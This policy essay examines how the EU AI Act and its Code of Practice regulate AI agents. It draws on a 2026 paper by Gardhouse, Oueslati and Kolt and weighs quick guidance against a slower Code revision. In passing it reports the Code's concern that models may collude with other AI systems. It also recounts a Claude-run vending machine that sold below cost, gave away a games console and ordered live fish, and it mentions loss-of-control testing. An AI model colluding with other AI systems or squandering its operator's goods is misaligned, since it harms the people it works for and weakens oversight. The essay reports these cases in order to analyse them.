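AI agents use tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little human supervision. They became common products only after Parliament and the Council had adopted the Act. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the Act fits agents badly because it assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that each company involved has a distinct role. These assumptions are less likely to hold when one company builds the agent's underlying model, a second supplies its tools and a third puts it to work.

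Most of their criticism concerns the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems. Those rules require accuracy, for example, which makes sense for a program that recognises images but not for an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance, where no single answer is correct. They also find the Act weak on privacy and fairness, and its oversight rules poorly suited to systems designed to work largely without human oversight.

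Gardhouse and colleagues rate the Code more highly. It requires extensive measures against misuse, and its evaluations have to cover models working with tools and scaffolding, not just models answering single questions. It also directs developers to consider whether a model keeps learning from its tasks or colludes with other AI systems. However, Gardhouse and colleagues warn that the discretion the Code leaves to providers could weaken the constraints on agents. A developer also can't foresee every risk that appears only when someone combines its model with particular tools in a particular setting.

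They use a vending machine to illustrate how unpredictable agents are. Anthropic's model Claude ran a small shop in the company's office and lost money, partly because it sold metal cubes below cost. With better models and oversight tools, the agent did much better there. But when the same system ran a machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. A developer that tested the agent only in its own office would have got repeatable results that were a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. The same gap could appear in a test for loss of control, where it would matter more than the money lost here.

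The Code's text hasn't changed since the article first appeared in March 2026. Some guidance relevant to agents has followed, but mostly on other questions. In May, the Commission published draft guidelines on when general-purpose systems, including many agents, count as high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues welcome them as much-needed clarity, but the guidelines don't cover how a developer should test the model inside an agent. The Taskforce's discussion of real-world use in July is more relevant, because monitoring after release can reveal failures that depend on the setting.

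The Scientific Panel may produce findings in 2027 that could affect evaluations without a revision of the Code, because signatories must take relevant information from the panel into account when they identify risks. The panel contributed to the Commission's November questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, and on 23 November it discussed the scope of its first work on evaluations, cyber risk and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

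### Quick guidance or a slower revision

The Code already contains the main duty for agents, which is to test the model in the way people will use it. Developers also need to know, for example, how long a run should last, which tools the agent should have, and in how many settings to test it. Guidance suits these questions because the right answers will probably change within a year. Waiting until 2027 for a revised Code would leave each developer to answer them alone.

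New duties are better added by revising the Code than by issuing guidance. A rule that every signatory must admit embedded evaluators, or must assume the same attacker in its hacking tests, would impose large costs and determine how much risk the public has to accept. More than 1,000 stakeholders contributed to the Code, while the AI Office selected 20 organisations for its workshop on evaluators. Participation in the Code was unequal and often frustrating, but people outside the testing business could at least see the drafts and object. A revised Code would also be easier to defend legally. If the AI Office introduced such a duty through guidance, a company could argue in court that neither the Act nor the Code it had signed contained it.

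The AI Office could make its guidance more open without losing much time. The workshop report took 14 weeks, and four weeks of public comment on a draft would have fitted into that period. The AI Office could also publish the guidance on external evaluations that it sent to companies in August, so that evaluators and researchers could point out where it is wrong or out of date.
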